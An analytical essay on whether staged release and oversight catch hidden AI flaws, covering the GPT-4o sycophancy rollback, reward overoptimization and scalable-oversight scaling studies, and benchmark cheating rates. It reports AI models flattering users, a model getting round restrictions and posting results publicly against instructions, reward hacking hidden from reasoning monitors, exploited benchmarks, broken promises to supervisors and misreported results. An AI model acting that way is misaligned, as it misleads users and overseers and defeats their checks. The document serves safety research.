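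### Five days of flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or eager to please. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the update's launch.

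| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests of ability, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI decided that the users' reaction outweighed the testers' unease. It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025) recounts that users complained the model was fawning. By Sunday, OpenAI could tell from their feedback and its own monitoring that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

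OpenAI's early diagnosis was that several changes had each looked beneficial but had together caused the problem. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because both counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so flattery alone could have improved the trial's results. The expert testers used a different standard, but they had only a feeling to weigh against those results.

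In this case, people noticed a fault within three days of release that OpenAI's checks had missed, and the company could reverse the update. But they noticed it because the flattery was so heavy. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people found an affirming AI more helpful than a neutral one, so a slightly milder update might have passed the same checks and drawn few complaints. OpenAI had also been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while before the update, so restoring the earlier version may not have fully removed the problem.

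OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models before launch, and block launches over concerns it couldn't quantify, even when user trials looked good. The last promise could help with faults that nobody has a test for yet.

### Problems found during limited use

OpenAI was more cautious in 2026 with a model that could work by itself for very long periods. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI first allowed only limited, monitored use inside the company. The model took unwanted actions that its tests hadn't covered. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. In one case, it was told to share its results only on the company's internal chat but posted them on a public website.

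OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It added a monitor that follows a whole task instead of judging each action separately. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained the new model to remember them better. That training addressed a cause of the misbehaviour, whereas Wentworth expects companies to train away only the signs.

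To confirm the fix, OpenAI replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. OpenAI then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

All five steps seem to have worked, but these failures were fairly easy to notice. One was a public post, and in another the model told the user what it was doing. The replay covered situations where OpenAI already knew of a failure, so it couldn't show how many failures the company hadn't found.

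Pausing a model also doesn't undo what it has already done. The public post described a faster way to train a small language model for an open contest. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but others had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The consequences in this case were harmless.

### When a fix removes the warning signs

Developers can often read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and some check it for signs of reward hacking. In one small training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for hacking to this reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose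 from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If hacking increased as much as the signs of it did, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell from 89 to 80. A developer who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking at about the same rate throughout training. This suggests that the penalty caused the silence, and the model need not have intended to hide anything. This was one small run, and Google didn't use it for any released model, so the effect might be larger or smaller elsewhere.

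A fix can also work only on the test that revealed the problem. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports several attempts to reduce misbehaviour in older Claude models. Training on cases similar to a test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a rather different task, reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs that behave well also helped.

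A developer who tests a fix only on cases like those used in training could think a narrow repair had solved the whole problem. OpenAI, however, reports that improving its long-running model's performance on tests based on real incidents led to safer behaviour in use. This may be partly because real use resembled those incidents. But OpenAI could count only the misbehaviour that its staff and monitors recognised.

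### How long to wait

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that capabilities should advance slowly enough for "risk prevention" to keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would include speed limits on AI improving itself, under which a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities.

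A wait reveals a flaw only if the evidence arrives in time and someone recognises it. Suppose a model does $n$ tasks a day, a share $p$ of them contain a serious fault, and people notice a fault with probability $d$ once it has had an effect, which takes $L$ days. If the wait lasts $T$ days and is longer than $L$, the chance that anyone notices at least one fault is about

$$1-e^{-n\,p\,d\,(T-L)}$$

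If the wait is no longer than $L$, the chance is zero. The table assumes that there are 10,000 tasks a day and that one in 100,000 has the fault.

| Length of wait | People notice 5% of faults at once | People notice 50% of faults at once | People notice 5% of faults after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 7% | 50% | 0% |
| 60 days | 26% | 95% | 14% |
| 90 days | 36% | 99% | 26% |

In this example, 14 days with good judges reveal more than 90 days with poor ones. But even perfect judges can't see an effect that takes longer to appear than the wait allows. Fourteen days would have been enough to catch GPT-4o's flattery, which took three days to appear. It would have been too short for the study by Kirk and colleagues, in which friendlier models lost much of their appeal over four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would have been long enough for that study, but not for effects that take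 years.

People also have to use the time well. Even two weeks could be valuable if they give the model varied work and have experts check the results, but they will learn almost nothing new by repeating tests that the model has already passed. A fault found on the last day leaves no time to diagnose and fix it, so a developer needs to be willing to extend the wait.

Waiting could reduce harm even if nobody finds the flaw in time. A flawed model that helps build its successor may pass the flaw on, and waiting limits how many successors can inherit it before anyone finds out.

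### Which flaws use reveals, and what could reveal more

How much developers learn from releasing a model depends on who can see the flaw and when.

| Flaw | Does ordinary use reveal it? | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious to most users | Usually within days | Release to a small group first |
| Visible only to experts | Only if an expert happens to look | Expert audits of work that users accepted |
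| Rare, or harmful to only a few users | Often not, because average ratings stay high | A search for the worst outcomes, with separate checks on vulnerable users |
| Slow to cause harm | Perhaps after many more releases | Follow-up of the same users over years |
| Something nobody thought to ask about | Perhaps only after it causes harm | Reviewers free to look for any kind of problem |
| Less noticeable after an attempted fix | No, because the problem seems solved | Tests unlike the cases used in the fix |

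Experts can audit a sample of accepted work rather than all of it. If they check 300 randomly chosen pieces and find no serious faults, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all accepted pieces have serious faults of the kinds those experts can recognise ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). The sample has to be random because one drawn from users' complaints would mostly reveal faults that users could already see.

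Developers could also measure how much people notice by planting harmless flaws during a limited release. If users report 5 of 100 planted flaws and 3 real ones, developers can roughly estimate that there are 60 real flaws in total ($3/0.05$). The true number could be much higher if real flaws are harder to notice than planted ones, and the estimate is very uncertain with so few reports.

Tests that developers keep out of training can show whether a fix works more widely. But if a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one that does best on such a test, this choice favours versions whose flaws the test misses. The test then becomes less informative, even though no model has trained on it. Developers therefore need to replace some tests periodically, or have outside evaluators run them and report the results only after the developer has chosen a version.

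To study slow effects, a developer could ask volunteers to use one model for a year or more and randomly assign each of them the old model or the new one. Researchers could then compare the groups without working out which of many models had affected each person. Some volunteers would have to use an outdated model, and the developer would have to keep it running and fix its security faults. The researchers would also have to choose what to measure, such as people's health, skills or relationships, and they might not think to measure the one that the new model was harming.

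## Whether unseen misalignment grows smoothly with capability

Releasing models step by step works best if each model's unseen flaws are only slightly worse than the last one's. How much worse they get depends on the share of flaws that judges miss, the harm each missed flaw does, and how strongly training favours work that looks good over work that is good.

These three quantities can move in different directions. Suppose one model's work contains 100 flaws, judges miss 30 of them, and each missed flaw costs $1,000 to fix. Its successor's work contains half as many flaws and judges miss the same share, but people trust it with larger projects, where each missed flaw costs $5,000. The total cost of missed flaws rises from $30,000 to $75,000, although the model is more reliable and the judges are no worse. The pull of training can also grow for a while without doing harm, because if judges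 are good, a model that optimizes only for their approval has to do good work to get it.

One view is that unseen misalignment will grow steadily with capability, so weaker systems will give early warning of what stronger ones will do. This fits OpenAI's belief that AI progress is continuous. Another view is that little will go wrong until models pass some threshold, and then a great deal will, so years of good experience would be weak evidence that later models are safe. Optimists expect the problem to shrink because AI reviewers, formal proofs and better training will improve faster than flaws become harder to see. All three views could be right about different kinds of work.

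### How a gradual change can have a sudden effect

Suppose reviewers have the same chance of catching each flaw in a project, and catch or miss each one independently. The table shows the chance that they catch every flaw.

| Chance of catching each flaw | Project with 5 flaws | Project with 20 flaws | Project with 100 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
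| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |

If a project has 20 flaws and reviewers' chance of catching each one falls from 99% to 90%, their chance of catching all 20 falls from about 82% to 12%, assuming the misses are independent. Whether this counts as a sudden change depends on what a missed flaw does. If each one does a little harm, the total harm grows in proportion to the average number missed, which rises from 0.2 to 2. If a single security hole is enough to ruin the project, the harm depends on the chance of catching every flaw. That chance falls less steeply when reviewers' misses are correlated, as they often are with AI reviewers, because the misses then cluster in fewer projects.

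Training can also turn a small difference in how often judges notice a habit into a large difference in how common it becomes. Suppose again that a habit makes work look slightly better, so it would become 1% more common each round without a penalty, and that the penalty reduces it each round by a tenth of the chance that judges notice it. The habit becomes rarer if judges notice it more than about 10% of the time and spreads if they notice it less. If it starts in 1% of outputs and training lasts 1,000 rounds, it ends up in about 0.1% of outputs when judges notice it 12% of the time, and in about 7% when they notice it 8% of the time. A new model's habit could fall below the 10% threshold by being only slightly harder to notice, with no obvious sign to the developers.

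### Gradual curves in reward models

The best evidence for steady, predictable change is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true ones. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised language models to score highly on those. The true score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

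Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised model's outputs have moved from the original model's. The simplest way to optimise is to generate $n$ answers and keep the one that the small reward model scores highest. The true score then follows

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ is how fast quality improves at the start, and $\beta$ is how fast exploiting the reward model's mistakes reduces that improvement. Quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back to its starting level at $d = \alpha/\beta$. Reinforcement learning follows a similar curve, $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$. These constants changed smoothly as the small reward models got bigger. Gao and colleagues worked out the first formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

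Gao and colleagues also compared two sizes of language model trained against the same reward model. The larger one started out better and gained less from training, but it exploited the reward model's mistakes about as much as the smaller one did. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The experiment also leaves out human misjudgements, because it treated the large reward model's scores as correct by definition. Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might stop holding once models could manipulate the reward model on purpose.

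Later work has extended these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits direct preference optimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of feedback. If $K$ is the KL divergence that developers allow and $M$ the number of comparisons that raters make, the greatest possible improvement grows roughly as

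$$\sqrt{\min\{K, \log M\}}$$

Optimising harder helps only until $K$ reaches about $\log M$, and can make the model worse after that. Collecting more feedback has sharply diminishing returns. Doubling the improvement that 1,000 comparisons allow would take about a trillion comparisons, because $\log M$ would have to be four times as large. The formula closely fitted the results of experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons.

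On this account, developers would gradually pass the safe point if they optimised each model harder without collecting vastly more feedback. But the theory treats raters' errors as random. If people consistently misjudged some kind of work, their feedback would be less useful, however much of it developers collected.

### Larger networks that suddenly did worse

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) reported sudden changes in much simpler systems. They trained networks of different sizes on nine flawed rewards in simulations of road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. With larger networks, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases, abruptly in four of them.

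In one traffic simulation, the aim was short journeys but the reward was for high average speed. Smaller networks let a car join the motorway, which slowed the other cars a little. Networks above a certain size stopped the car on the slip road and left it there. This raised the average speed, because the cars on the motorway moved faster and greatly outnumbered those joining, but the stopped car made no progress. Nothing about the smaller networks' driving would have suggested this behaviour. Pan and colleagues concluded that extending visible trends isn't enough to catch every case of reward hacking.

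However, anyone who looked at the road would have seen the stopped car, and only someone who relied on the average speed would have missed the change. So the study shows that a bad strategy can appear abruptly, but not that competent judges would miss it. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect such changes automatically by comparing each network's behaviour with that of a smaller, trusted one. Each of the three detectors they report did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one of five tasks.

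### Overseers that improve too

Human judges don't become much more capable from one year to the next, but AI overseers do. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, compared how fast overseers and the models they oversee improve. They used four games in which one model tries to get something past another: a party game of hidden roles, a debate before a judge, an inspection of computer code and a role-played scenario. Every model played both parts and received an Elo rating for each, as chess players do. If the overseer's rating is $E_G$ and its opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer's chance of winning is

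$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

An overseer rated 200 points below its opponent therefore wins about 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points below wins about 9%.

Engels and colleagues expect a model's skill at a game to stay flat while the model is too weak to play properly, rise with general ability, and flatten once there is nothing left to learn. A simple counting game showed all three stages. The slope of the rising stage varied a lot across the four main games. Debate was the most favourable for oversight, because more capable judges did better while more capable debaters did not. Code inspection looked worse, because overseers barely improved with general ability and their opponents improved quickly. But the stronger opponents did better mainly because their altered programs more often worked. Working alterations by stronger models were no harder to detect than those by weaker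 ones.

Oversight can fail gradually if the overseer improves more slowly than the system it oversees. Suppose the two start out equal at a game, and with each generation the overseer gains 100 Elo points while its opponent gains 200. The overseer's chance of winning then falls from 50% to 36%, 24%, 15% and 9%. If the overseer's skill stops rising, as a human judge's might, its chance of winning falls faster.

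Engels and colleagues also estimated how well oversight would work in a chain where each model supervises a slightly stronger one. With a final model 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, the best number of steps gave an estimated 51.7% chance of success in debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% in the other games. A judge who guessed in debate would be right half the time, so 51.7% is close to chance. The measure of general ability came from users' choices on Chatbot Arena, so it may partly reflect how good answers look.

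In all of these games, the researchers instructed a model to beat its judge. A model that makes an ordinary mistake, or has picked up a bad habit in training, isn't trying to beat its judge, so the success rates don't apply to it. The difference in slopes might still apply, because it suggests that judging work could keep pace with producing it on some tasks and fall behind on others.

### What recent models have done

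In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, a much newer paper, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) had language models read the records of 3,810 runs in which agents had passed a benchmark task. A pass counted as a violation only if the record contained evidence of a deliberate exploit that affected the grade. The table shows the share of passes on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems, that counted as violations.

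| Developer | Older model | Newer model | Newest model in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7: 24% | Claude Fable 5: 73% | Claude Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The cheating rate fell with each company's third model, although the trend from the first two suggested that the third would cheat on nearly every task it passed. Much of the cheating involved looking up a solution that the benchmark had accidentally left accessible. The models ran in different setups, so the newest ones may have had less access to those solutions, and Luo and colleagues don't attribute the fall to better alignment. They also checked whether the rate fell because Fable 5.1 passed fewer of the tasks that are easy to cheat on. This explains little of the fall, because Fable 5 had cheated on 67% of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed.

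This favors the optimists, but it concerns a kind of cheating that leaves a clear record and that companies know about. Luo and colleagues put undeserved passes in a separate category when a weak checker had accepted the work and nothing proved intent to exploit the checker. These passes are closer to the flaws that nobody is hiding, and the rates in the table exclude them.

Another benchmark, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), had agents write 30 programs, from a reader for a simple data format to the core of an operating system. The agents could run tests of individual features, but not a second set of tests that combined the features. Nearly every agent got close to full marks on the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden test scores was smaller for more capable models and larger for longer programs. For each tenfold increase in program length, the 90th percentile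 of the gap rose by about 27 points, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation. *SpecBench* treats the whole gap as reward hacking, but an agent that honestly failed to make its features work together would also produce one.

If the 27-point figure holds, doubling the length of a program adds about 8 points to the gap and tripling it adds about 13. Suppose a new model reduces the gap by 10 points on programs of every length. If users then ask for programs twice as long, the gap will still be about 2 points smaller than before. If they ask for programs three times as long, it will be about 3 points larger, and they won't be able to detect the increase from the visible tests.

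Harder tasks seem to have a similar effect, though not always. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), most of five recent models cheated more at text-based games as the games got harder. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found less cheating on the harder of two sets of programming problems, perhaps because cheating was also harder there.

The optimistic view also requires checking tools to improve, and making them larger isn't enough. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs consisting of a good answer and one written to exploit a known weakness. The models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of cases, and the largest, with 20 billion parameters, did worse than several much smaller ones on most kinds of weakness. When the other answer left out hedges, one small model scored the good answer higher only 21% of the time. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*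 (2026), a larger model and a better reward each reduced hacking, but the best combination still had a hacking rate of 11.9%.

### Fewer broken promises and a stronger pull

The benchmarks mostly measure flaws in finished work. The most direct evidence on the effect of training itself comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, by Højmark and colleagues, which tested successive versions of OpenAI's o3. The researchers used invented documents to teach one copy of the model that its grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and to teach another copy the reverse. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish a coding task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

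| What the model had learned about its grader | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

The grader's preference changed the rate of broken promises by 16 percentage points in the early version and 78 in the late one. But a developer who tested the model only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty would have seen broken promises fall from 24% to 9%, and probably concluded that training was making it more honest. A model can therefore become more responsive to its grader's preferences while its visible misbehaviour declines.

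The researchers found a similar trend on trivial matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. When the disagreement was between users and OpenAI's leaders instead, the results changed much less, so the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to everything in the documents.

The grader's influence rose strongly and almost steadily on two of the four main coding tests. On the other two, it rose less and the evidence was mixed. The study covers a single training run, mostly with short tasks, and vigji looked for the same growth in Olmo 3 and did not find it. The strength of the effect also varies between models. Højmark and colleagues examined two open models that others had trained to cheat on coding tests. The grader's influence on one choice of coding style had risen from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

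### Tests that models outgrow

In Redwood Research's essay on current models, Greenblatt points out that models misbehave most often on tasks near the limit of their ability. Each new model can do harder tasks, so a fixed set of tasks becomes easier and misbehaviour on it falls, whether or not the model behaves better on the hardest work people now give it.

For example, suppose every model misreports its results on 30% of tasks near the limit of its ability and on 2% of easier ones. If half the tasks in a test are near an old model's limit, it misreports on 16% of the test. If only a tenth of the same tasks are near its successor's limit, the successor misreports on 4.8%. The developer could announce a 70% drop in misreporting. But if users have moved on to harder tasks, half of which are near the new model's limit, they would still get misleading reports on 16% of their tasks.

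Impossible tasks avoid this problem because no model can become capable enough to complete them. Anthropic described its Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far on essentially every measure. According to Greenblatt, however, the model still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks after clear instructions not to, much like earlier models. But impossible tasks can't measure how often judges miss a flaw, because anyone who knows a task is impossible knows that a reported success must be false.

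Greenblatt would expect behaviour near the limit to get worse as models improve, unless people make specific efforts to prevent it. At the beginning of 2025, he expected the main problem to become blatant cheating that people could often detect afterwards. By April 2026, he thought "Slopolis", in which AIs produce poor work that looks good, was more likely. If he is right, counts of detected cheating could fall while the share of flaws that judges miss rises.

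### Whether experts would see the flaw first

A flaw that most people would miss in a strong model's work might be visible to an expert in a weaker model's work. This is the main reason to hope for early warning, and it relies on the same difference in skill as sandwiching. Lattner's review of the AI-written C compiler is an encouraging case, because models were still weak enough then for an expert to see the problem plainly.

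But the weaker model may not have the flaw at all. An expert who watched the smaller traffic networks would have seen cars joining the motorway normally. Or the model may have the flaw but make so many ordinary mistakes that nobody notices it. Suppose a habit of making work look finished spoils 2% of a model's outputs and ordinary mistakes spoil another 30%. The habit then accounts for one bad output in 16. If a later model has the same habit but ordinary mistakes spoil only 3% of its outputs, the habit accounts for two bad outputs in five, even though the later model is far better overall.

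Experts also do no better than anyone else when nobody has thought to ask about the harm or when it hasn't happened yet, as with leaded petrol in 1925. Early warning is therefore most likely where ordinary judges lack time or knowledge, and where the weaker model is already good enough that its remaining mistakes form a recognisable pattern.

### A measurement that could decide it

To choose between the three views, researchers would need to run the same study on several generations of models. Judges would approve or reject each model's work in a fixed time, and researchers would then check those decisions by a more thorough method, such as hidden tests, formal proof or weeks of expert review. The answer key would also have to become more accurate as models improve, since *TheoPhysEval* found that a strong model's apparent mistakes can be the experts' own. Each model would attempt one set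 of tasks shared by all the models and another near its own limit, such as tasks it completes correctly about half the time.

| View | Share of flaws missed on the fixed tasks | Share of flaws missed on tasks near each model's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | Could rise or fall | Rises a little each generation, close to the forecast |
| Sharp rise past a threshold | Could rise or fall | Close to the forecast for several generations, then far above it |
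| Decline as checking improves | Falls | Falls too, at least for judges with the latest tools |

Researchers have to make the forecasts before each new model arrives, because a curve drawn afterwards can make almost any result look smooth. Gao and colleagues, for example, predicted the results for 60,000 answers from those for 1,000. Some judges should work without AI and others with the best tools available at the time, because the optimistic view is mainly about judges who have those tools. Researchers could estimate the harm from each missed flaw by recording what it costs to repair, and measure the pull of training with a test like Højmark and colleagues'.

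Such a study would have to be large. If judges missed 30% of one model's wrong answers and 35% of the next one's, researchers would need about 1,400 wrong answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need versions of the models saved during training, because a sudden jump between two releases looks the same as a fast but steady rise if they test only the released models.
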